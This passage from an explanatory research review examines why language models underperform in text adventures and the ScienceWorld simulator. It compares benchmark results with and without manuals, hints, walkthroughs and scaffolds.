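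Aiken also found a small piece of direct evidence that models remember parts of the game. *Zork* has a "loud room" where noise interferes with the player's commands until the player types "echo". Some models typed it as soon as they walked in, without any sign of working it out, so they evidently remembered the solution. To separate memory from reasoning, Aiken built a version that changes the facts of the game, so that a jewelled egg in a tree, for example, becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom. If models do much worse in this version, their ordinary scores must depend partly on recall. Aiken had not published that comparison when he introduced the test in April 2026.

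People also find *Zork* hard. Aiken invited members of a programming retreat to play for an hour through the same software. Newcomers to the game got about as far as the models did, except for one run of Claude Sonnet, which got further. This was an informal event without published scores, and an hour is short for a game that people used to play over weeks. Still, the newcomers presumably understood every word, so their results are a reason not to treat a score of 50 as a sign that a player fails to understand the text.

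People do much better with a guide. Affine Layer gave a human player and several models the text of the manual, a map (for models that can read images) and a guide to completing *Zork I*. The person scored all 350 points in 360 actions. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 in 348 actions, after the evaluator had removed a command filter that was confusing it. In April 2026, Affine Layer added GPT-5.4-pro and wrote that the model almost finished the game but could not complete it because it had died earlier. The results table gives a far lower score than this implies, so the exact result is unclear. Each model played only once. Because the players were given the solution, these games cannot show that a model would find it, but they do suggest that the best models of early 2026 could carry out most of a very long procedure.

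Other researchers let the agent attempt each game many times. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares several methods on ten Jericho games, including *Zork I*, with a total of 1,000 steps per game. The simplest agent played 20 separate episodes of 50 steps. The paper's own method, GLoW, instead picks out promising positions from earlier attempts, returns to them and explores from there. It got the best results of any language-model method in seven of the ten games. In three, it also beat every agent trained by reinforcement learning and every program that searches ahead through possible moves.

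This comparison, with three runs of each method, is more careful than the personal tests. However, its scores are the highest each method reached in any attempt, and the agents saw a list of valid actions at every step. A player who can return to a good position after every mistake faces a different problem from one who must continue after losing a lantern. Written advice can have a similar effect across attempts. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), an agent that received a revised list of commands after each episode improved from 10 points to 25 over six short episodes of *Balances*, a game about spells.

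Agents trained on *Zork* itself have not solved it either. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), two recent agents trained by reinforcement learning, one of which also learned to play other games, each scored 44 points. That is only about 5 points more than the best trained agent in Tsai and colleagues' comparison. Since trained agents also score low, a failure to use knowledge from reading cannot be the only reason for prompted agents' low scores. Some of the difficulty comes from the game itself, where useful actions are rare and rewards are far apart.

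*Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, an independent test by Entropic Thoughts, scores only the opening of a game. It lists small early achievements, such as answering the phone and getting out of bed in *9:05*, and counts how many a model earns in a limited number of turns. BetaNews reports that the other games were *Lockout*, *Dreamhold* and *Lost Pig*. Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did well in the easier games, while smaller models struggled to earn even basic achievements. Entropic Thoughts calls the test difficult and says its own author might score zero, because even skilled players often look around instead of making steady progress.

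### A ten-room game that models could not have read about

Solutions to almost every game in these tests have been online for years, so Derek James, who writes about testing language models, built a new game in April 2026 and did not publish it. It has ten rooms, and the player has to find three keys and unlock the final door.

The hardest puzzle involves a rotating room. The player finds a handle in one room, fits it to a crank in a second room, and turns it, which rotates a third room. The third room has openings on only two sides, and the player can enter or leave it only where an opening lines up with a neighbouring doorway. A diagram beside the crank marks the open sides in green. Because the crank is two rooms away from the room it turns, the player has to turn it, walk away to see what has changed, and work out that the crank caused the change.

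In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, James reported that every model he had tried by June 2026, up to Claude Opus 4.8, had failed. By then he had built an elaborate scaffold that kept a map and an inventory and made the model propose hypotheses, choose actions to test them, and revise them after seeing the result. The models followed this procedure but drew the wrong conclusions. Some thought the diagram was what they had to change. Others thought the crank opened exits in the room they were in. Even those that connected the crank to the rotating room usually misread the diagram. A green mark on the south side meant that someone in the room to the south could now walk north into the rotating room, but the models looked for a new exit to the south of wherever they were. A few got through the room by luck.

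In these failures, the models followed the general procedure that James's scaffold had given them, which was to form and test hypotheses. They failed because they had false beliefs about what the crank did in this particular dungeon. They acted on those beliefs, so this was not a knowing-doing gap.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to finish the game, again with James's scaffold. It took 76 turns, against 48 for perfect play. It first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but found nothing changed there. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock elsewhere, went to check, and on the way back noticed that a passage to the north had opened. From this it worked out what the crank did and corrected its record of causes and effects. Later it had seven unsuccessful turns with a magnifying glass, and it had to go back for a lantern that it had put down but needed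 for the same puzzle. An earlier model, Fable 5, had worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but never finished the game.

This is a single success in one person's test, with no success rate over repeated attempts. James had also adjusted the scaffold the night before, so it is unclear how much the new model contributed. He had been improving the scaffold for four months on the same ten rooms, so it may suit this game better than others. The game was private, but his published articles had explained the crank puzzle, including what the green marks meant. It seems unlikely that Claude Opus 5 was remembering them, because it made many wrong guesses first.

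The result overturns the impression from June that models could not link an action in one room to an effect in another, even with a purpose-built scaffold. It is unclear whether the same ability would get Claude Opus 5 through *Zork I*, because the full walkthrough takes more than 300 steps and none of the larger tests of human-written games has included the model.

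## Do models play better when they are given the manual, hints or the solution?

Models get much further in text adventures when they have hints about the particular puzzles they face. A general manual made no visible difference to their scores in *Zork I*, and in a small test, no model reached the full score even with a complete guide to the game. Researchers put the hints, manual or guide in the model's context, and for the hints and the manual, they also ran the model without them for comparison. If a model still fails when it has the information, lacking that information cannot be the only cause.

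An improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the information, or it may have had it as parametric knowledge but not used it until it appeared in the context. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they added JEV's own earlier answers to the history. JEV then chose better actions, even though it could already work out everything in those answers. An improvement therefore measures how much having the information in the context helps, and some of that help may come from reminding the model of what it knew.

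The kind of information matters too. A manual contains general facts and procedures, such as how to word a command, while a hint covers one puzzle. A walkthrough gives the next step only if the player has carried out all the earlier ones. None of them includes the player's current location or inventory.

### The manual of *Zork I*

In *Playing With AI*, Berry Gerrits tested how the manual affects chatbots' play in *Zork I*. A script passed text between the game and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. With a short prompt, the models were told only that they were playing *Zork* and should answer with valid commands. A longer prompt added material from the original manual on movement, the wording of commands, combat, conversation, general strategy and the aim of the game.

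Gerrits also tested "extended thinking", a setting that lets a model reason for longer before it answers. Each version of a model was to play five games of up to 500 moves with each prompt. A game ended early if the player died or the model typed "I give up".

Neither the manual nor extended thinking made a visible difference to the scores. The models averaged less than 10 per cent of the 350 points, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75.

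Gerrits attributes the low scores to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. ChatGPT, for example, returned several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. It scored lowest but played long games, because it kept repeating commands that achieved nothing and never typed "I give up", which only Claude did.

This may explain some of the wasted moves, but a simpler explanation for why the manual did not help is that the models probably already knew most of it. The short prompt named the game, and Claude wrote during one game that the maze in *Zork I* "has a specific solution". A model that has read about the maze has probably also read about the trophy case and the usual commands. If so, the longer prompt added little knowledge, and the result suggests only that ignorance of the rules was not the models' main difficulty.

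The experiment could also have missed a small effect, because five games per model and prompt are few when a single unlucky fight can end a game. The paper reports 40 games in total, but six model versions playing five games with each of two prompts would make 60, so it is unclear how many games each comparison is based on. The games were also not fully independent. The chatbots could consult their earlier chats, so a model with the short prompt may have had access to the manual from a previous game. Gerrits suspects that the manual would help a person considerably, but did not test any people.

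Even with a manual, a model has to work out what it will need next in its own game. In the maze, where the rooms have identical descriptions, Claude considered dropping objects to mark its path. Gerrits calls this redundant because the model could look up its earlier moves. But players of these games have long used the same trick, since a list of moves does not show whether two identical descriptions belong to the same room. The method was sound, but Claude also had to choose an object it could do without. In one game, it left its lantern behind as a marker and later entered a dark area without a light.

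### Hints for particular puzzles

*TextQuests* is a better test of supplied knowledge because its hints address specific obstacles. Each of its 25 Infocom games can take a person more than 30 hours and requires hundreds of precise commands. At every step, the model receives the full record of the game so far, writes brief reasoning and enters one command. The run ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the model finishes the game.

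The software automatically saves the game at each step, and the model can return to any earlier position. Human players also save their games to recover from mistakes. This feature noticeably improved the models' play. It also makes the results easier to interpret, because a death or a dead state need not ruin the whole attempt if the model realizes it should go back.

The benchmark measures progress by checkpoints because the games' own points often reward exploration instead of advancing the story. If *P*(*g*) is the highest percentage of checkpoints that the model had completed at any time in game *g*, then the overall result for *N* games is

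average progress = (1/*N*) × Σ *P*(*g*)

Since the measure uses the highest percentage, a model loses nothing by returning to an earlier position.

Each model played the games once without help and once with the complete InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets, in its context. The booklets contain series of hints, many of them cryptic, rather than a walkthrough. In the invented game with the dark cellar, the first hint might be "Have you looked around the kitchen?" and a later one "You will need to carry a light". Even the later hint would not help a player who had forgotten where the lamp was.

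The last column of this table shows how much of the progress that a model missed without hints it achieved with them.

| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Share of missing progress gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 49 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 10 |
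| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0 | 18.1 | 7 |

Without hints, GPT-5 was 62.2 points short of completing every game. The hints added 33.4 points and left 28.8, so they closed a little over half of the shortfall:

(71.2 − 37.8) / (100 − 37.8) = 54 per cent

This is strong evidence that the best models fail in large part because they lack information or do not think of it. It also fits the result for the manual. The two tests used different models and games, so they are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that models know how such games work but often do not know how to solve particular puzzles.

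The remaining 29 points do not measure the knowing-doing gap, because they may include other failures. A model may have misunderstood a cryptic hint, and so not known the solution, or understood the hint but failed to recognize the situation it applied to. The history could grow to more than 100,000 tokens, and models sometimes believed they had picked up an item when they had not. A model with that false belief would give the wrong answer if asked about the item, as well as take the wrong action. The cap of 500 steps may also have stopped some games too early, although the researchers found that longer runs added little progress.

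Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini got almost equally far without hints but finished 28 points apart with them, so using supplied information is evidently a separate ability from playing well without it. The weaker models had the same hint booklets as GPT-5, yet most of their shortfall remained, so a lack of hints was not their main problem. They may have been unable to interpret the hints, find the relevant one in a long document, or carry it out.

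Each model had only one run in each condition. An average over 25 games is less vulnerable to luck than a score on *Zork* alone, but a difference of a point or two between models means little. The results also date from 2025. The Center for AI Safety, which built the benchmark, has since begun to rank frontier models on a public dashboard. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the ranking uses a model's average over a whole set of tests, so it does not show how much hints help the newer models.

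### A complete guide to the game

Affine Layer gave models a full guide to *Zork I*, so they didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzles. Most still fell far behind the human player, who had the same material, and their mistakes show how a guide can stop being useful.

Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely and almost reached a painting, one of the game's treasures. But it had picked up a leaflet at the start, and the player could not climb a chimney on the route while carrying this extra object. The model did not recover. When the evaluator added an instruction to drop the leaflet and ran the game a few more times, the model scored up to 98 points. Affine Layer left that score out of its results because it was the best of several attempts with a modified guide. Still, the score suggests that this failure came largely from missing information, even though the guide was supposed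 to contain the solution.

In other games, the model had the instructions but had missed an earlier step. DeepSeek's chat model tried to attack a troll with a sword it did not have, then attacked with a lantern, and quit after 32 actions. DeepSeek's reasoning model also reached the troll without the sword, and restarted the game. OpenAI's o1 followed the guide fairly well until it had the painting, then wandered underground collecting more treasures than it could carry. It did not get back to the house within its 200 actions.

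A mistake by o3-mini looks more like a failure to use a fact. The model found a rainbow and shouted at it to make a pot of gold appear, although according to the guide the pot was at the other end. This could be a knowing-doing gap, but nobody asked the model where the pot was. It may instead have overlooked that part of the guide or been mistaken about which end it had reached.

The set-up also made it harder to follow a long plan. Reasoning models did not keep their reasoning from one step to the next, so at each step they had to work out their place in the guide from the record of the game. Affine Layer gave no advice on how to reason because it wanted the models to play with the same information as a person. This makes the comparison with the human player fairer, but a model might follow a guide better if it could keep notes.

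Affine Layer writes that GPT-5.4-pro nearly finished the game, but the table lists only 15 points for it after 400 actions, compared with 222 for o3-pro. Affine Layer reports that the model lost 10 points by dying earlier, which also seemed to prevent it from getting a map it needed at the end. But losing 10 points cannot explain a score of 15 in a nearly complete game worth 350. The number may be an error, or it may not reflect how far the model got. Until someone resolves this, the result is poor evidence on whether GPT-5.4-pro can follow a guide.

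Each model played only one game, so the standard results show some ways a model can fail with a solution in its context, but not how often it fails.

### A list of commands to copy

The most complete help is the exact list of commands to enter. Cui and colleagues included such a test, called Simon Says, in *TALES*. In the basic version, the software gives the model one action at a time to repeat. In Simon Says with Memory, the model gets the whole list at the start and must enter the commands in order. Each correct command earns a point, and any mistake restarts the game.

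The model only has to find the next item on the list. It needs no scientific facts, map or puzzle solution, and it does not have to work out how to word a command. Even so, Cui and colleagues report that advanced models struggled and that only nine models achieved a high score on the most difficult version. A lack of knowledge about the task cannot explain the failures, since the list contained all the necessary information.

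They are still not clearly cases of a knowing-doing gap. A model that has entered 40 commands and lost its place may believe that the next one is number 43. If asked, it would probably name number 43, so its mistake would be a failure of state tracking. In a knowing-doing gap, the model would name command 41 when asked and then enter a different one. The researchers did not test for this.

Models that did well at Simon Says also tended to make more progress in the rest of the suite. The correlation was 0.83, so a straight line through the results would account for about 69 per cent (0.83 squared) of the variation between models. More capable models do better on most tests, so the two results could rise together even if copying a list played no direct part in the games. The correlation therefore doesn't show that models fail in adventure games because they cannot keep their place in a long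 plan.

Difficulty with copying commands explains little of why the strongest models struggle with the Jericho games. Cui and colleagues evaluated only models that scored at least 90 per cent on a 100-step version of Simon Says with Memory, so these models could follow a long list of commands almost perfectly. Yet no agent averaged even 15 per cent of the points on the Jericho games, which people wrote for entertainment. There, the models had to work out the commands themselves and adjust them whenever the game did not respond as they expected.

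### Rules, advice and practice in an unfamiliar game

Like James with his unpublished dungeon, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, wanted a game that models were unlikely to have memorized. It chose *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game, and had the models play a digital version through text. The player explores a wilderness and overcomes obstacles. The part of the game used for the test lets the player achieve up to 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play.

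Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. The researchers gave the models the rulebook, a card database and a map, and encouraged them to take notes. The models played the game 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of the games counted towards their score. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement with practice, and still achieved far fewer objectives than one experienced player, who had achieved 20.

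The models were bad at managing fatigue, the game's main danger. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so a player who takes less fatigue has more time to pursue objectives.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced person | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused fatigue. They had the rule that an empty deck ends the day, so ignorance of it does not explain their play. But they may have misjudged whether removing a threat was worth using a card. Researchers would have to ask the models about particular moves to tell whether they misjudged this or judged correctly and failed to act on it.

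Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. They achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for something close to an answer key. But the guide was not much like an answer key, because the models still had to turn its advice into moves. In late July the researchers replaced it with a guide that recommends a specific deck and lists explicit steps, and Epoch AI later noted that this guide had a larger effect. More specific help therefore improved play more, just as hints helped more than a manual in the Infocom games.

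The size of that larger effect is not public. According to the benchmark's page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI has analysed the guide and learning experiments internally since September 2026 instead of publishing charts of them. It still publishes each model's main score, which is now the better score from the last two games in a run of ten.

Scores could also depend on how the software handled the history. When a model's context reaches a set length, the software condenses it, and the model has to rely on what remains and on its notes. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software condensed its context at 250,000 tokens than when it did so much later. That difference is nearly three objectives, about the same as the benefit of the first guide. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the shorter limit. A poor score after receiving a guide may therefore depend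 partly on how a model's context is managed.

The results have changed quickly since July. Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under conditions as similar as possible to the models', and 13 of them stayed in the experiment. At the time, it offered them a bonus for scoring at least 10, which it labelled "better than AI". Since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the best models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best person. The players came from the researchers' networks and had varied experience of the game, so they are a useful reference but not a representative sample.

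According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same approach. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had worked out how to use it fully. They could look up the card's text and lacked only an understanding of what it made possible. They therefore failed to draw a conclusion from supplied facts, which is not a knowing-doing gap. The researchers have since banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning they wanted to test.

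Newer models also benefit more from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after eight practice games with its score when it has only two games and must do its best immediately. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

In these practice games, the models must supply their own knowledge by writing notes. In July, an audit by Generality Labs found that they often left contradictions uncorrected and filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The models therefore failed to improve early on partly because they hadn't recorded useful lessons to act on. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice.

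## Why do models that can explain an experiment fail to carry it out in ScienceWorld?

Most failures in ScienceWorld seem to be procedural rather than scientific. Models word commands in ways the simulator rejects, leave a room without noticing that a command has failed, or repeat the same actions when the stove is broken. One of the stronger models of 2026 comes close to the maximum score in a simplified version, while a small model fails more than 99 per cent of its attempts. These failures do not prove a knowing-doing gap, because the models were not stopped where they went wrong and asked for the right next step.

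### An exam question turned into an experiment

A language model can answer an exam question by stating that ice melts on a stove, but in ScienceWorld it has to find the ice and a source of heat, then melt the ice. This let Wang and colleagues test whether the model had the procedural knowledge to apply the fact.

ScienceWorld was also meant to improve how explanations are graded. Evaluators often compare a model's written explanation with a single reference answer, which can underestimate the model's performance by up to 40 per cent. A list of commands also explains how to do something, such as melt ice, and the simulator can run the commands and check whether the ice melted. But the list does not explain why the method works. An agent could melt ice by imitating an expert without being able to say that melting takes heat, so a good score is evidence only of procedural knowledge.

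Much of the metal fork test involves no science. The agent starts in a random room and has to find the fork, whose location is given in the task description only as "around the kitchen".

| Stage | Command or action | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fork | walk to the kitchen | navigation, search |
| Declare the object | focus on metal fork | following instructions |
| Take it | pick up metal fork | wording |
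| Find the equipment | walk through the hallway to the workshop | navigation, search |
| Start the circuit | connect battery cathode to orange wire terminal 1 | science, wording |
| Add the fork | connect metal fork terminal 1 to cathode in red light bulb | science, wording |
| Close the loop | make the remaining connections | science, wording, state tracking |
| Read the result | examine red light bulb | science |
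| Give the answer | move metal fork to blue answer box | following instructions, wording |

The four stages that involve the circuit require scientific knowledge, and three of them also depend on how the agent words its commands. If the agent uses a second wire for the return path, the loop needs five connections. Some of the wording is specific to the simulator. A real fork has no terminals, but ScienceWorld gives every non-electrical object two invisible ones so that the agent can wire it into a circuit. A model could explain circuits correctly and still not produce the phrase "metal fork terminal 1".

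The parser is otherwise fairly flexible. It accepts both "go to" and "move to", and if the agent asks for an apple in a room with two, it returns a numbered list to choose from. But combining the 25 types of action with about 200 types of object gives roughly 200,000 possible commands at each step, most of them meaningless.

In ScienceWorld's conductivity task, an agent that already knows that metal conducts electricity could put a metal fork in the box for conductors without building a circuit to test it. Wang and colleagues therefore paired this task with one where the object has a name like "unknown substance B" and randomly generated properties. Knowledge of real materials doesn't help with such an object, so the agent has to do the experiment or guess. If a model does much better with the fork, it is probably using what it knows about metal. But a guess between two boxes is right half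 the time, so a correct answer alone does not prove that the agent did the experiment.

### What earns points

Each task has a few required goals that are the same whatever method the agent uses. In the melting task, the agent must focus on the substance and turn it from a solid into a liquid. Each task also has 2 to 15 optional subgoals that earn further credit, such as turning on the stove or warming the substance by 10 degrees. The total score ranges from 0 to 1, and later papers usually report it out of 100.

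The "focus on" command records which object the agent intends to work with but changes nothing in the simulated house. Requiring it prevents the agent from getting credit for melting something by accident. In some tasks the agent also uses it to give an answer, for example by focusing on the longest-lived of several animals. An agent that melts the ice but forgets to focus on it misses a required goal, even though its experiment worked.

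Partial credit makes an average score hard to interpret. An agent could average 50 by completing half of the tasks and getting nowhere in the rest, or by getting halfway through all of them. This matters when asking whether an agent can carry out a procedure, because it may earn credit for the early steps of an experiment that it never finishes.

Some mistakes also make a task impossible to finish, such as letting the only suitable plant die. Cui and colleagues note that the player can restart a ScienceWorld task on command, which makes these mistakes less serious if the agent recognizes them. Recognizing them takes skill, however, and some weaker models got stuck restarting the game repeatedly.

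Wang and colleagues also provided five optional simplifications. For example, an agent can teleport to any room, find every container already open, and grow plants in self-watering pots. These settings remove much of the navigation, search and waiting but leave the science unchanged.

### The agents of 2022

The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, which learns by playing, scored highest of the original agents. It averaged 0.17 with a cap of 100 steps and has only 1.5 million parameters. Two language models with 11 billion parameters each scored 0.08, even though they started from a model that already answered science questions well and then learned from more than 200,000 examples of an expert program's moves.

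All three chose from a list of valid commands. When the language models had to write their own, the commands were so often invalid or useless that the models scored zero.

The appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper weakens the comparison, which they mostly present as evidence that reading about science is little help in doing it. A smaller version of the science-trained language model, with 770 million parameters, scored 0.17 after copying the same expert, matching the network. The larger version did worse, and the researchers say they cannot rule out unsuitable training settings as the cause. The network also trained differently, practising each task for 100,000 steps in each of eight parallel copies, while the language models only studied an expert's moves.

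A model with extra training on science questions scored 0.17, compared with 0.15 for a model of the same size without it. The difference is only two points out of 100, but it suggests that such training may help a model carry out tasks.

None of these models was a prompted agent, and nobody asked them about the experiments they failed. The results show that a model trained to pass science exams could do very badly at simple experiments, but they don't show that it had the relevant knowledge at the time and failed to use it.

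### Good plans and bad commands

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SwiftSage*, tested newer models that could plan an experiment in words. They adapted three existing prompting methods to ScienceWorld:

- SayCan has a language model rank possible commands, and a separate function then re-ranks them by how feasible they are. It scored 33.8 out of 100.
- ReAct, which has the model write short thoughts between its commands, scored 36.4.
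- Reflexion, which lets the model try again with notes on its earlier failures, scored 45.3.

ReAct and Reflexion both needed people to write examples of correct subgoals for each type of task, along with complete sequences of commands. Models using these methods therefore had a suitable procedure in their context but still earned less than half of the points, so not knowing the steps of such experiments is unlikely to be the main reason they failed.

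Lin and colleagues give two other reasons. Language models wrote sensible plans but struggled to turn them into commands the environment would accept. They also coped badly with obstacles. In some versions of a task, the stove is broken and the agent has to find another source of heat. In others, there is no soil in the room and the agent has to dig some up outside with a shovel. The right next step in these cases depends on what has just gone wrong, so a correct general procedure is not enough.

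SwiftSage divides the work between two models and scored 84.7. The first, Swift, is a small language model with 770 million parameters, trained on an expert program's solutions. At each step it reads the task, the score, the last ten commands and their results, the contents of the room, the inventory and a list of rooms it has visited, then writes the next command.

Swift does well at the start of a task but tends to repeat pointless commands when something blocks its way. The expert solutions contain only the shortest correct route, so they never show how to recover from a mistake. When Swift gets into difficulty, a set of hand-written rules passes control to Sage, a large model such as GPT-4. Sage first answers five questions in a single response:

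1. Which objects does the task require, and where might they be?
2. Which of them are still missing?
3. What are the important subgoals?
4. Which subgoals are complete, and which comes next?
5. Has the agent made a mistake, and how can it fix it?

In a second stage, Sage turns its answers into a series of commands, using templates that show the accepted wording. The system queues and runs these commands, so it does not have to call the large model at every step.

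Lin and colleagues regard the fourth and fifth questions as the most important. Both concern the current situation, and none of the five is a direct question about a scientific fact. The templates handle wording separately. The design therefore reflects the view that prompted agents fail because they lose track of progress, do not repair mistakes, and cannot express their plans in the simulator's language.

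The high score only partly supports this view, because SwiftSage is not purely a prompted agent. Swift had trained on the same types of task with other objects and starting positions, so it might have learned to boil water before being tested on boiling tin. Some of the 48-point advantage over ReAct must come from that training, so the figure does not measure how much GPT-4 alone would gain from better prompts.

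### Replies that the agent ignores

Two years later, some prompted agents came close to SwiftSage's score without any worked examples. Cui and colleagues tested models with the same short instruction and 100-step cap they had used for the Jericho games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 82.3 and OpenAI's o1 averaged 80.1, but GPT-4o averaged 61.4, the largest Llama 3.1 model 51.8, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 15.8.

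Cui and colleagues list sparse connections between locations among ScienceWorld's difficulties, so these agents probably had to walk from room to room. They also found that the models reasoned noticeably worse there than in ALFWorld, where the tasks are much shorter. The average scores don't reflect this difference, because ALFWorld, unlike ScienceWorld, gives no credit for an unfinished task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 75.0 in ALFWorld and scored higher in ScienceWorld.

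The most common failure was ignoring the simulator's replies. In a typical case, the agent misworded a command to pick up an object, received an error message, and left the room without trying again, so it later lacked an object the experiment required.

Leaving the room would show a knowing-doing gap if the agent, when asked just after the error message, would have said that it should try again. If the agent believed it was carrying the object, the failure was in state tracking. Cui and colleagues studied the transcripts but did not question the agents, so either explanation could account for why the agents ignored the environment's replies.

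Claude 3.7 Sonnet had this problem even though it wrote out its reasoning. It averaged 76.5, compared with 82.3 for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered without reasoning first. Scores typically varied by about 3 points between runs, so the difference is unlikely to be luck alone. Cui and colleagues found that the newer model failed to respond to critical feedback and sometimes relied on outdated facts about the game. The software discarded the model's reasoning after every step, and its reasoning at one step sometimes contradicted its reasoning at another.

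Discarding the model's reasoning after each step is a plausible cause, because a model that worked out why a command had failed would have to work it out again at the next step. But the comparison uses two different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. o1 also reasons before it answers, and it scored almost as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Scores in 2026

Current results range from almost complete success to almost complete failure, and the tests differ greatly. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 24 of the task types. They report that the model "mostly saturates" ScienceWorld by itself, meaning that it scores close to the maximum. They plot the scores but give no exact average.

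Kumar and colleagues gave this agent a lot of help. They switched on every available simplification, so it could teleport and did not have to open containers. The prompt listed the types of command and included a complete solution to a task of the same kind, with the reasoning behind each step. For example, a model that had to boil lead might first read how another agent had boiled orange juice in a blast furnace.

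The result is still good evidence that a strong model can carry out an experiment once it has the procedure. The model had to adapt the example to a new substance, find the right equipment, and word every command in a form the environment accepted. The result is much weaker evidence of whether the model could devise the procedure itself or keep track of the experiment during a long walk through the house. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 82.3 in the earlier test suggests that a strong model does not need all of this help, though that model also had more room for improvement.

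The other result from 2026 concerns a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is open and has 7 billion parameters. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* with a prompt that explained the format of commands but did not list the ones that would work. The model completed 0.73 per cent of its attempts. Even with 64 tries at each task, it solved only 9.5 per cent of the tasks at least once.

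Much of the model's failure came from commands that had no effect. In 85.6 per cent of its steps, the simulator carried out no action, either because it did not recognize the wording or because the action was impossible at that moment. An attempt lasted 27 steps on average, so only about four commands per attempt had any effect. Many experiments take far more than four successful commands, so the model would have failed at them however well it understood the science. The model also spent nearly half of its steps repeating the same cycle of commands and replies.

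The same model averaged 12.6 points out of 100 in the tests by Cui and colleagues, which seems much better than completing 0.73 per cent of attempts. Their agents were allowed more steps, but partial credit probably explains much of the difference, since an agent can earn points for a few successful commands without completing the task.

Stronger models seem to have overcome much of the wording problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large enough models rarely issue invalid commands in easier tasks. They also gave two smaller models a checker that rejected impossible commands before they reached the simulator. With one style of prompt, the checker alone did not improve the results of one of them, Qwen3-14B. Invalid commands were evidently not its only problem, although the checker told it only that a command was unavailable, not why.

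### Hard science or long procedures?

If a lack of scientific understanding caused the failures, agents should do worst on the tasks with the hardest science. Wang and colleagues report scores for each of the 30 tasks, so we can roughly test this for the agents of 2022. The table compares random choice among the valid commands with the small network and one of the 11-billion-parameter models that copied an expert.

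| Task | Random choice | Small network | 11-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a non-living thing | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Identify the longest-lived animal | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Mix a secondary colour of paint | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Mix a tertiary colour of paint | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Melt a substance | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Test the conductivity of a named object | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
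| Test the conductivity of an unknown one | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Study inheritance in a known plant | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Melting a substance involves some of the simplest science in ScienceWorld, but its scores are among the lowest. The agent has to find the substance, put it in a suitable container, take it to a heat source and wait. Identifying the longest-lived animal requires a fact that a child would probably find harder, but the agent only has to find the animals and focus on the right one. The two paint tasks are a closer comparison because both rely on the same idea about mixing colours. Making a tertiary colour takes more rounds of mixing, and both agents scored less than half as much on that task as on the other.

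The inheritance task does not fit this pattern. The agent has to grow two generations of plants and count how often a trait appears. This involves harder science and a longer procedure than melting something, yet both agents scored higher on it. They may have earned credit for early subgoals, such as planting the seeds, without getting close to finishing. Scores on different tasks are therefore not on a common scale. Random choice beat both agents at finding a non-living thing, probably because almost everything in the house qualifies.

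The conductivity tasks are better evidence because they differ mainly in whether knowledge of real materials can help. The large model did about equally well on both, and the network did better on the one where such knowledge is useless. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents struggled so much with basics like navigation that they never got to use what they knew. If so, knowing more science would have helped them little.

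Che and colleagues' small prompted model completed 5.83 per cent of attempts in biology, 1.07 per cent in classification, 0.09 per cent in both measurement and electricity, and none in chemistry. ScienceWorld's chemistry tasks require no advanced chemistry, since the agent mixes paints or follows a recipe that it can find and read in the house. The higher rate in biology may be because it includes the tasks about animals' lifespans, which an agent can finish with few commands. With so few successes, though, one or two easy tasks could account for most of the difference between subjects.

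They also tested whether it helps to know what the simulator will do next, which school science does not cover. They trained one copy of the model to predict the simulator's reply to a command. Its accuracy on commands it had not seen in training rose from 37 to 72 per cent, but it still completed only 1.65 per cent of its attempts. Another copy received rewards decided by a virtual coin flip, which carried no information about ScienceWorld. That copy predicted no better than the original model, yet it completed 1.25 per cent of its attempts and solved 16 per cent of the tasks within 64 tries, compared with 11.5 per cent for the copy trained to predict.

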